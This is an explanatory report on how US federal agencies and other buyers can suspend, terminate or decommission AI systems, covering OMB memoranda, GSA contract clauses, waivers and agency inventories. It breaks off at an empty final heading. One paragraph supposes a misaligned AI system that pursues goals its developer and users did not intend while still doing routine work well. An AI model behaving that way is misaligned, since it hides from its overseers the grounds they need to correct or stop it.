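# How buyers of AI systems can stop using them: procurement rules, contracts and vendor lock-in

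## What it takes for a buyer to stop using an AI system

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence buy it. A hospital, bank or government department pays for access to a system that another company trained, and its staff use it to draft letters, sort applications, write software or answer the public. If the system turns out to be harmful or unreliable, a regulator or court may be able to order it off the market, and the company that made it can withdraw it. The buyer can also stop using it without waiting for any of them. How easily it can do so depends on the rules it works under, the contract it signed, how its staff get access to the system, and how much their day-to-day work relies on it. Companies mostly keep their contracts confidential, but the US federal government publishes its purchasing rules and standard clauses, so it is the easiest place to see how a buyer can stop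 using a system.

### From developer to deployer

The developer is the company that trains an AI model. The vendor is the company that sells the system to the buyer, and may be the developer or another company, such as a reseller. An integrator builds another company's model into its own larger product and supplies that product. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

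Real supply chains can involve more roles. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many contracts for the whole US government, published a draft contract clause for large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the four supplier roles in that draft: the developer, the integrator, an operator that hosts the model and runs it on cloud computers, and a service provider that delivers the finished application to government users. GSA later dropped the four definitions, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Suppliers still divide the work this way, and one company may do several of these jobs.

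The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, has about as few companies between it and the AI developer as a buyer can have. Jamison (2026), in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*, reported that OPM planned to use more AI after an agreement with OpenAI under OneGov, a GSA programme of government-wide deals with technology companies. More than 70 percent of OPM's staff already used large language models, and the agency had access to four AI tools. An agency in that position uses the developer's own product, so it can stop by closing its accounts, and its staff would still have other tools.

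A federal agency that buys a product with an AI model built in may have no account with the model's developer and no access key to cancel. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend and manage, gave an example of such a product in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It is a tool that uses a language model to summarise cybersecurity incidents for a security operations centre, the team that watches an agency's networks for attacks. Vought warned that when an agency buys through a third party, the information it can get and its chance of having the product changed both depend on how willing the developer is to cooperate through that third party.

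Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, noted that AI providers in the supply chain may have no contract with the government and may not know that they support a federal contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, wrote in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors are integrators or users of AI and do not control the underlying model. An agency therefore often has no contract with the company that can alter the model. But the integrator usually controls whether its own product keeps calling the model, which may be enough for a buyer that wants to stop using it.

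### Four parts of the power to stop

When people say that the buyer of an AI system "can always switch it off", they may mean that the buyer has a duty to stop using it, a legal right to stop, the technical means to stop, or the practical ability to carry on without it.

A buyer's duty to stop using an AI system comes from a rule or an order. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires US agencies to stop certain uses of AI that lack required safeguards. An order can also name a single supplier. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* mentions as background that the government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A buyer without such a duty may still stop, but someone inside the organisation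 has to argue for it, usually against colleagues who like the system.

The legal right to stop using an AI system comes mainly from the contract. Nobody can force a customer with an ordinary subscription to log in, so the right is largely about whether the buyer must keep paying for a system it has turned off, whether leaving early breaches the contract, and whether the vendor must return the buyer's data in a form that another system can read.

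The technical means depend on how the model reaches the buyer:

- Where the buyer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's computers, each request carries a key, a long password that identifies the customer. The buyer revokes the keys, closes the staff accounts, and further requests fail.
- Where the model is a feature of a larger product, an administrator may be able to turn the feature off and keep the rest. The federal rules allow for this, since the Executive Office of the President applied them to the AI functionality and left the remainder of the information system alone. If the product has no such setting, the buyer has to ask the vendor.
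- Where the buyer hosts its own copy, it shuts down the machines. This is possible with an open-weight model, which GSA's final clause defines as one whose parameters are public while the corresponding training code and data are not. The parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The buyer needs nobody's cooperation to stop. By the same token, the developer cannot recall the copy if the buyer would rather keep it.

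A large organisation may well have the same model through more than one of these routes. Cancelling its access keys doesn't remove the model from a search tool that another department bought, so the organisation has to find everywhere it uses the model before it can stop completely.

To carry on its work without an AI system, a buyer needs usable data, some time, and either a second system or people who can still do the work by hand. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told agencies to attend to data portability and to whether systems can work together, so as to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". That advice is about the moment of purchase, when a buyer has the most choice.

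Any one of the four can be missing. Suppose a federal benefits office uses a language model to sort claims by urgency, and the model has started to put urgent claims at the back of the queue.

A buyer may keep using a faulty AI system if it lacks any one of four things: a rule that obliges it to act, a contract it can leave, a way to turn the system off, or enough staff to take over the work. Consider an office that finds errors in a model it uses to sort claims. If no rule obliges the office to act, a manager with a backlog target can leave the model on for months while a working group looks into the errors. If the contract runs for three years with no way out, the office can stop using the model but must keep paying for it, which gives it a reason to judge the errors more leniently. If the model sits inside the office's case-management software and only the integrator can disable it, the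 sorting continues until the integrator ships a change. And if the office moved its clerks to other jobs a year ago, it can turn the model off but has nobody to sort the claims.

A buyer can check its rules, contract and settings in a few days, but it is harder to know whether it can manage without the system until it tries.

### Suspension, termination and decommissioning

Suspension means the buyer temporarily stops using the system while the contract stays in force. Termination ends the contract. A buyer terminating for convenience does not have to show that the vendor did anything wrong, while one terminating for cause claims that the vendor failed to meet the contract's terms and may have to prove it. (Vought's M-26-04 uses the term "for default" instead of "for cause".) Decommissioning means removing the system, which includes cutting access, recovering data, and replacing or rebuilding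 whatever depended on it.

GSA's final clause, which took effect in October 2026, treats suspension, termination and decommissioning separately. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the suspension term, which lets the government suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only for performance problems, and only until the contractor had dealt with them. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor can owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order's value. On a $2 million order, the contractor would owe at most $500,000, and the agency would have to pay any removal costs above that.

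Each step can happen without the others. An agency can suspend a system for a month and then resume using it without terminating the contract. It can also terminate a contract and later find that an old script still sends data to the model. Suspension suits a buyer that suspects a problem but has no proof, because a mistaken suspension interrupts service for some weeks, while a mistaken termination may lead to a lawsuit or a new round of bidding. But the work still has to get done during those weeks, so a buyer with no fallback will find suspension almost as hard as leaving for good.

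### What one buyer's stop leaves running

When one buyer stops using a hosted model, the model keeps running for everyone else. The developer typically serves many customers from the same model, and revoking one customer's keys ends only that customer's requests. In the invented case above, the benefits office that turns its model off protects its own claimants, but the same software keeps sorting claimants badly at another office. A stop may still have wider effects, since the vendor loses revenue and other buyers may hear of it and review their own systems, but those effects depend on other people's decisions. Only the developer, or a government with authority over it, can withdraw a hosted model from all its users at once, and even the developer can't do so after publishing the model's parameters.

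A buyer's ability to stop using an AI system matters most if many institutions rely on the system and it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer and users did not intend. Early evidence of misalignment would probably be suggestive and open to dispute. Buyers could act on it soonest, because they could revoke their access keys the same afternoon, whereas a regulator would need to open a case and a developer would want to investigate before withdrawing a product that earns much of its income. But buyers may also be the least willing to act. A buyer that stopped would lose the service immediately, and if its competitors kept using the system, it alone would bear the losses while the danger, if real, would hardly shrink. Daily experience might not push it to act either, because a misaligned system might go on doing its routine work well.

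### How the rules bind a US agency

A federal agency answers to three layers of rules when it buys AI. OMB sends memoranda to agencies and tells them what they must do. Acquisition regulations govern how agencies buy and supply standard clauses for their contracts. The contract itself binds the vendor. Five OMB memoranda matter for stopping the use of AI:

- **M-24-10** (March 2024): Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set minimum practices, such as testing and impact assessment, for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and told agencies not to use AI that fell short.
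- **M-24-18** (September 2024): Young (2024), in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, carried those requirements into purchasing and told agencies to take steps against vendor lock-in, the state in which leaving costs so much that a buyer stays.
- **M-25-21** (April 2025): the Executive Office of the President replaced M-24-10, put a single category of "high-impact" AI in place of the earlier two, and kept a duty to stop.
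- **M-25-22** (April 2025): Vought replaced M-24-18 with new purchasing guidance that still warns against dependence on one vendor.
- **M-26-04** (December 2025): Vought told agencies to write requirements on truthfulness and ideological neutrality into contracts for language models, with termination as the sanction for a vendor that refuses to correct a breach.

The last three are current. M-26-04 lapses in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, includes no later memorandum devoted to AI.

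These memoranda are instructions from the White House to its own agencies. Young wrote in M-24-18 that it created no rights or obligations for contractors or the public. To demand a refund from a vendor, an agency needs a term in the contract; an OMB memorandum is not enough. Turning a memorandum into a contract term can be slow. President Trump signed the executive order behind M-26-04 in July 2025, Vought issued the memorandum in December, and GSA circulated two drafts of its clause before the final version took effect on 19 October 2026, almost fifteen months after the order. By then, as Will reported, the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared from the text, and contractors owed only "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual. To avoid waiting for formal rulemaking, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition regulation that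 contracting officers can use in the meantime. Once the clause is in a contract, it overrides the vendor's conflicting terms of service.

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued from the end of September 2025 (180 days after the memorandum). It applies to existing contracts only when an agency renews or extends them. M-25-22 and M-24-18 both exempt common commercial products with AI built in. A word processor that suggests text and corrects grammar would probably be exempt, unless people buy it mainly for its AI.

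All five memoranda exclude national security systems, which come under separate policy, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply M-26-04 to them where practicable. In *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a June 2026 presidential directive that called for deeper partnerships with AI companies.

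## The US rule that agencies must stop using non-compliant AI

In March 2024 Young, then the director of OMB, issued memorandum M-24-10, which gave federal agencies until 1 December to bring their riskier uses of AI up to a set of minimum practices or stop them. M-25-21 replaced it under a new president but kept that duty. Under both memoranda, each agency decides which of its uses meet OMB's definition of the riskier category. If an agency decides that a system falls outside that category, the rules don't require the agency to stop using it, however badly the system performs.

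*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traced the rule to about a decade of work by civil rights groups, academics and government staff on the harm that automated decisions can do. That work informed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House white paper published in October 2022. A year later, President Biden signed an executive order requiring OMB to write minimum practices for government AI, drawing partly on the Blueprint. Friedler and Selbst found that some of M-24-10's instructions on testing match the Blueprint's wording. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she has both first-hand knowledge of this history and a stake in it.

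President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But two statutes that also required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI remained in force: the AI in Government Act, passed in 2020, and the Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022.

### M-24-10: comply by December 2024 or stop

An agency first had to classify each current or planned use of AI. A use was rights-impacting if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation, and the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, opportunities or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if the output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB did not define "principal basis" in either memorandum.

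Young also listed purposes that she presumed to fall into these categories, including controlling the safety functions of dams, diagnosing patients, screening job applicants and detecting benefits fraud. The presumption applied whenever an agency used AI to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. This is wider than "principal basis", since a tool can significantly influence a decision without being the main basis for it. Only the agency's chief AI officer, the senior official responsible for its use of AI, could overturn the presumption. The officer could not delegate this decision, and had to document a risk assessment of that system in its setting and report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

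Once a use was in either category, the minimum practices followed. Before using the system, the agency had to:

- write an impact assessment that weighed the expected benefits against the risks;
- test the system in conditions close to those of real use;
- have an office that had not worked on the system's development review the results.

While the system ran, the agency had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, train the staff who operated it and arrange for people to step in where a decision could do serious harm. For rights-impacting systems, the agency also had to check for disparities between demographic groups, consult the communities affected, tell people when the system had contributed to a decision against them, and give them a human review. Where practicable, it also had to let them opt out. Because a buyer seldom has the vendor's source code or training data, Young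 let agencies test a system by sending it queries and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results.

The draft set the deadline at 1 August 2024. Many commenters thought that was too soon, and OMB moved it to 1 December, according to its published response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An agency that could not comply by then had two ways to keep a system running.

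An agency could ask the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for an extension of up to one year for a particular use of AI that could not feasibly meet the requirements in time. The request had to reach OMB before 15 October 2024 and include a justification, an explanation of how the agency was limiting the risk in the meantime, and a plan to comply fully. OMB would not renew an extension.

The chief AI officer could also waive one or more of the practices for a specific system without asking OMB first. The officer had to assess that system's risks and then find in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver had no fixed end date, but the officer had to report it to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it was still valid, and publish a summary with the reasons.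 Agencies used both waivers and extensions, and some departments used extensions heavily.

Even after meeting the December deadline, an agency had to stop using a system "as soon as is practicable" if monitoring showed that the system's risks to rights or safety exceeded an acceptable level and mitigation did not reduce them enough. This continuing duty depended on how the system behaved, whereas the deadline was mostly about whether the agency had done its testing and paperwork. A footnote left each agency to work out how to decommission AI that it already used in March 2024 without significantly disrupting essential government functions.

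### M-25-21: one category and a new deadline

In an April 2025 memorandum, the Executive Office of the President merged the two categories into one, called high-impact AI. AI is now high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on listed interests, including civil rights, health, infrastructure, strategic assets, and access to housing, credit or jobs. The memorandum again lists purposes that OMB presumes to be high-impact. The list still includes fraud detection, but Friedler and Selbst noted that it drops election systems and a wide range of educational uses.

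The new presumption is weaker than the old one. It covers a listed purpose only where the AI "serves as a principal basis" for the agency's decision, so an agency can avoid it by arguing that its staff give the output less weight. It is also easier to overturn, because "an appropriate agency official" can do so by sending written documentation to the chief AI officer, who may reverse the decision at any time and must give it to OMB on request. (A table at the end of the memorandum also lists yearly reports of such decisions to OMB, which doesn't quite match the main text.) OMB added that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But according to a footnote to the same passage, AI can form part of a decision process in a listed area without being high-impact.

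There are now seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. The official who accepts the risk must sign the impact assessment, and an internal reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on it. According to Friedler and Selbst, the new administration cut the duty to notify people of adverse decisions, the right to opt out, and every use of the words "equity" and "bias". They were more struck by how much it kept, including the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public inventories of AI uses, and the duty to stop using non-compliant AI. They also cautioned that some cuts may be just editing, since the text shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700.

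Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. The next sentence of M-25-21 requires them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply, but gives no date. Most agencies presumably assumed the same deadline applied, though a strict reader could argue that the requirement took effect at once. M-25-21 has no extension clause, but replacing M-24-10 had much the same effect as extending its deadline. An agency with the longest possible extension under M-24-10 would have had to comply by 1 December 2025. On the more natural reading of M-25-21, it gained four more months, by which time M-24-10 was two years old.

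The continuing duty remains in a different form. When high-impact AI is not performing at an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies again. If proper risk mitigation is not possible, the agency must stop using the AI. Requiring a plan is sensible because an agency that has already worked out how to manage without a system can turn it off sooner. But OMB did not say what the plan should contain, and it dropped the phrase "as soon as is practicable", so the memorandum does not indicate how quickly an agency must act.

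The grounds for a waiver are the same as before. The exemption for pilot programmes is new. A pilot can skip the minimum practices if:

- it is of limited scale and duration;
- the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency keeps a central record;
- people can opt in and out where possible;
- the agency applies the practices where practicable.

OMB set no maximum number of people or months. Young had excused only the evaluation of possible purchases and testing under controlled conditions.

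| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI. OMB presumed this for listed purposes where AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. | High-impact AI. OMB presumes this for listed purposes where the output is a principal basis for the decision. |
| **Who decides that a listed use falls outside** | The chief AI officer in person, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
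| **Deadline** | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| **Duty to stop later on** | As soon as practicable, if mitigation does not bring the risk down far enough | Discontinue under a plan while performance is inadequate; cease if mitigation is impossible |
| **Ways out** | Extension of up to a year from OMB; waiver from the chief AI officer | Waiver from the chief AI officer; certified pilot |
| **Publicity** | Public summary of each waiver and each decision that a listed use falls outside; yearly certification of both | Public summary of both; yearly certification of waivers only |

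### A fraud model under both rules

Suppose a federal agency that pays a benefit uses a vendor's model to score claims for fraud. When a score passes a threshold, the software freezes the payment and sends the claim to an investigator. The model flags 2,000 claims a month, and at first 200 of them turn out to be honest. Then the agency redesigns its claim form, and the model misreads one of the new fields. It still flags 2,000 claims a month, but 600 of them are now honest, so each month 400 more people wait for money the agency owes them.

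Under M-24-10 the agency would have had to treat the model as rights-impacting from the start, because detecting fraud against government services was on the list and the model plainly influenced who got paid. Monitoring should have picked up the rise in errors. The agency then had to try to reduce the risk, perhaps by raising the threshold, having an investigator look at each claim before the freeze, or asking the vendor to retrain the model on the new form. It also had to tell the people whose payments it froze, so complaints would have started to arrive even if nobody was watching the figures. If the error rate stayed at 30 percent, the agency had to decide whether the risk was still above an acceptable level and, if it was, stop using the model as soon as practicable. But Young set no figure for an acceptable level, so an agency that thought catching 1,400 bad claims a month justified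 a 30 percent error rate could have kept using the model.

Under M-25-21, the same model is presumed to be high-impact because the software freezes payments based on the score alone. The agency must monitor the model, mitigate its errors and give claimants a timely human review where appropriate, but it is not required to notify them. If performance stays poor, the agency must carry out its plan to discontinue the model until it complies again. If no fix works, the agency must abandon the model.

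If the model instead only recommends a freeze, and an investigator has to click to approve it, an official can write to the chief AI officer that the investigator's judgement, not the score, is the principal basis for freezing the payment. If the officer does not overrule this, the minimum practices and the duty to stop no longer apply. Investigators who receive 2,000 recommendations a month may well approve nearly all of them, leaving the same 600 honest claimants waiting for their money. M-24-10 would have made it harder to avoid the minimum practices this way, since the model would still "significantly influence" the outcome, although a chief AI officer could have reached the same result with a risk assessment.

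Neither memorandum would require a state office to stop using an AI model to run a federally funded benefit, even if a federal agency had to stop using an identical model for a benefit it runs itself. Commenters asked OMB to extend the practices to state and local governments that run federally funded programmes, but OMB replied that federal financial assistance was outside the memorandum's scope.

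### The agency as its own judge

OMB had practical reasons to leave these judgements to agencies. Friedler and Selbst pointed out that agencies reported more than two thousand uses of AI in 2024, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' suicide risk. OMB's one technical office could not oversee them all, and a health department, unlike OMB, has doctors who can assess a medical system.

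The drawback is that the people who decide whether a system must stop often want it to keep running. M-25-21 makes this more likely, because OMB told agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encouraged agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use. In the fraud example, that would be someone responsible for how much fraud the agency catches, who understands the system well but has a strong reason to leave it on.

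A recent example from federal hiring shows how loosely an agency can interpret the rule. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memorandum of 27 August 2026 from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), still treated M-25-21 as the governing policy and advised other agencies on how to apply it. OMB presumes that AI used for decisions about federal employment is high-impact. Yet OPM concluded that AI for evaluating applicants generally isn't, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, because the official's review then supplies the justification. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, defended the advice in a blog post, *Hey Siri Hire a Federal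 Employee*, writing that agencies had been "overly cautious" while the average federal hire took 87 days.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that he welcomed clear instructions but worried about this part. A tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will probably strongly influence who gets the job, yet under OPM's reading it would be exempt from the safeguards. He has a point, because the tool would save officials little time if they re-examined the evidence on every applicant, and OPM promotes these tools partly to make hiring faster. The more time a tool saves, the less likely officials' review is to be independent in the sense OPM describes.

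For uses that remain high-impact, OPM let agencies either implement the minimum practices or ask the chief AI officer for a waiver, and it supplied sample wording for the waiver. It did not list stopping use of the AI as an option.

In principle, OMB could catch an agency that judged itself too leniently, because it can ask for the agency's records and hold accountability reviews. When one commenter on the November 2023 draft of M-24-10 doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using AI, OMB cited the two AI statutes and its older authority over federal information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB answered that it had several ways to oversee agencies and did not think it "necessary or appropriate to precommit" to those consequences. It also declined to ban particular uses, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, saying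 that the memorandum already barred agencies from using AI whose benefits did not outweigh its risks.

So an agency that keeps using a non-compliant system faces no fixed penalty. The people it affects can't use the memorandum to make it stop, because OMB wrote that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. Friedler and Selbst concluded that the rule's effectiveness will depend on each administration's willingness to enforce it, and that pressure from civil society and public attention would help.

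Canada's rules give an outside body more say than M-25-21 does, which lets an agency classify a system and accept its risk without outside approval. Friedler and Selbst described how a Canadian department fills in a questionnaire about a planned system, which produces a risk score. A senior official in the department can approve a low-risk system, but a system at the highest level needs approval from the Treasury Board, OMB's Canadian counterpart. However, the department answers the questions itself and can lower its score by promising to mitigate risks.

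### Waivers where dependence is greatest

The waiver for critical operations has the awkward effect of favoring offices that depend more on their models. For example, two offices might have failed to test their models, and testing might require switching each model off for three months. One office uses its model occasionally and has clerks who can do the same work. It cannot plausibly claim that three months without the model would be an unacceptable impediment, so it must test the model or stop using it. The other office moved its clerks elsewhere years ago and would have to suspend payments, so its chief AI officer has a good case for a waiver.

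The office that most needs to know whether its model works therefore has the best argument for a waiver from testing it. The rule also gives an office no benefit for keeping a fallback, because an office that still had clerks to do the work would lose that argument.

A waiver is reasonable when compliance would do more harm than running an untested model, as could easily happen if payments to thousands of people stopped for three months. The other ground for a waiver covers that situation, because it applies when meeting a requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall. The critical-operations ground adds cases where compliance would seriously disrupt the agency without making the public less safe.

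Several commenters on the 2023 draft thought chief AI officers had too much discretion over waivers. They suggested publishing waivers, reviewing them periodically, putting time limits on them or abolishing them. OMB agreed to require public disclosure and a yearly certification that each waiver is still valid. It did not adopt a time limit, so an officer can certify the same waiver year after year. A limit would at least have given an office that depends on the AI a date by which to rebuild its fallback.

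It is less clear whether a waiver can cancel the duty to stop using a system that turns out to be dangerous. A chief AI officer can waive "requirements in this section". In M-24-10, the continuing duty to stop was one of the minimum practices in that section, so an officer could have waived it under the memo's wording. M-25-21 puts the duty to stop when risks cannot be mitigated in its opening pages, outside the section on minimum practices, so a waiver does not seem to apply to it. An agency that wanted to keep its system could argue that the opening pages merely summarise the detailed rules.

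### National security systems

Both memoranda exclude national security systems. Federal law defines these as systems used for intelligence work, military command or weapons, plus certain others, such as those that handle classified information. Several commenters on the 2023 draft feared that an agency could cite a trivial security purpose to classify policing or immigration tools as national security systems and so exempt them from the rules. Others asked what would happen to systems with both security and civilian uses.

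OMB replied that it had no choice, because Biden's executive order reserved these systems for a separate national security memorandum. It added that agencies should not make the designation lightly and that statute limits the grounds for it. This answers the worry about trivial purposes fairly well, at least on paper. OMB did not change the text to address systems that serve both purposes.

M-25-21 keeps the exclusion and refers agencies to other policies, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices for their ordinary systems, though OMB encourages them to follow the practices. The Defense Department is not exempt, so if it used AI as a principal basis for promoting civilian staff on an ordinary personnel system, it would have to follow the practices or stop using the AI. But it does not have to list its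 individual uses of AI in a public inventory. M-24-10 required it to publish totals for those uses, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they complied, but M-25-21 does not. DiMolfetta reported that the June 2026 presidential directive told national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard advanced models and their data centres against foreign adversaries.

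## How agencies have applied the rule

Federal agencies have reported dropping only a small number of AI systems since OMB first told them to stop using any that didn't comply with its rule. The main public record is civilian agencies' annual inventories of their AI uses. Agencies mark some entries "retired" but seldom explain why, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an agency stopped because of the rule or would have done so anyway.

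### What agencies listed, postponed and retired

Forty-one agencies listed roughly 2,133 uses of AI for 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). Of these, 351 (16.5 percent) were rights-impacting or safety-impacting, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). For 2025, the latest year with a government-wide inventory, agencies listed more than 3,600 uses and labelled 445 of them (12.3 percent) high-impact.

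The high-impact share fell partly because NASA changed what it reported. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to list research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA's extra entries, the share would have been nearly 14 percent.

The regulated uses are concentrated in a few departments. GovExec (2026) reported 447 uses at Health and Human Services (HHS), 367 at Veterans Affairs (VA) and 314 at Justice. The VA labelled 59 percent of its entries high-impact, Justice 36 percent and Homeland Security 23 percent, while HHS labelled only two entries, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The VA has about 217 high-impact uses, nearly half of the government's total.

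At the first deadline, in December 2024, OMB gave many agencies one-year extensions. These covered 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). If all of them are among the 351 regulated uses, OMB postponed the deadline for nearly three in five. The agencies cited difficulty with independent evaluations, impact assessments and reducing new risks. M-25-21 replaced the rule before the extensions ran out, so the agencies never had to bring those uses up to the 2024 standard or stop them.

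Waivers have been rare, at least in public. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reviewed about 20 agency compliance plans that autumn. Most described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had granted one. By April 2026, the Energy Department had at least one waiver in use. Its chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. But the department also classed the tool as not high-impact, and tools in that class don't need a waiver. An agency that can reclassify a use as not high-impact has little reason to seek a waiver, which its chief AI officer would have to certify again every year.

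Agencies marked roughly 9 percent of the 2025 entries, about 325 uses, as retired. That figure covers every level of risk and includes any systems that failed the minimum practices as well as projects that ended for ordinary reasons, such as a newer tool or a finished contract. Agencies began publishing the lists in January 2026, before the April deadline.

An agency can stop many AI uses at once for reasons far from the rule's purpose, as the Small Business Administration (SBA) did. The SBA gave the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, an internal list of 21 AI uses for 2024. By March 2025 it had decommissioned, paused or never deployed each of them, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The SBA attributed the pause, which came before M-25-21 was issued, to new executive orders and to any change in priorities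 under its new technology chiefs.

### How agencies planned to stop a system

OMB required each agency to publish a plan for complying with the memoranda. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024) describes a procedure for shutting down an AI system. The AI Governance Board, working with the chief information officer's office, issues a termination order. Staff then revoke access to the system, halt its operations, and secure, keep or destroy its data. An incident response team coordinates the shutdown and afterwards reviews what went wrong. The plan sets no time limit for any of these steps.

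OPM (2024) promised faster action, with "immediate cessation" of a non-compliant system's operations. If the system had an authorization to operate, the formal security approval that a federal IT system needs before it runs, OPM would suspend that too. A review and a plan to fix the problem would follow. OPM did not name the official who would order the stop. Its chief AI officer decides on waivers, and its governance board has to meet only twice a year, so an immediate stop presumably depends on someone acting between meetings.

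Neither agency explained in its termination procedure how staff would do the system's work once it was off. This hardly matters for a chatbot that drafts emails, but it could deter officials from ordering the shutdown of a system that processes retirement claims.

The details DHS has published cover how to keep a non-compliant system running. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, Langevin (2026) summarised the department's waiver process. The chief AI officer consults other officials, writes a risk assessment of the system, reports the waiver to OMB and reconsiders it each year. Langevin compared four agencies and found their procedures uneven. The Labor Department had a form for assessing impact but no separate waiver process, and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington was still writing its policy. She also called the 2025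 waiver standard more permissive than the earlier one, which seems wrong, since both memoranda allow waivers on the same two grounds.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their preparations and compared the answers with updated inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table adds what DHS and Justice had done by the summer.

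| Agency | What it did about high-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued every use that fell short, without giving a number; listed one remaining high-impact use |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, without giving a number; had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| VA | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
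| State | Retired one use that had been a pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two |
| GSA | Terminated nothing for non-compliance; published an inventory without risk levels |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled one use as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
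| DHS | Missed the deadline; updated its inventory in July, retired three high-impact uses and moved another back to the pilot stage |
| Justice | Missed the deadline; had posted no update by August |

Labor and NASA come closest to confirming that the rule stopped any systems, but neither said how many. At the VA, State and DHS, a total of nine high-impact uses left service or moved back to an earlier stage, but none of the three agencies publicly tied those changes to the rule. A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory listed one use as newly retired.

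In December 2024, DHS (2024) wrote that it was "exceeding government-wide standards on transparency, accountability, and responsible use". FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that DHS updated its inventory more than three months after the 2026 deadline. DHS retired three systems. The first was the "Hurricane Score", which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since February 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person in immigration proceedings was to abscond. The second was a résumé-screening tool that ICE had deployed only in January 2026. The third helped the Coast Guard spot people in distress in the water.

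Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at Brookings, guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped in the way the agency intended. A failed impact assessment and embarrassment are also plausible explanations, and the public inventory doesn't show which is correct.

DHS also moved a licence-plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to the pilot stage, where it may be exempt from the minimum practices. The earlier entry listed every safeguard as in progress, and DHS deleted those fields without explaining the change.

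### Reclassified uses

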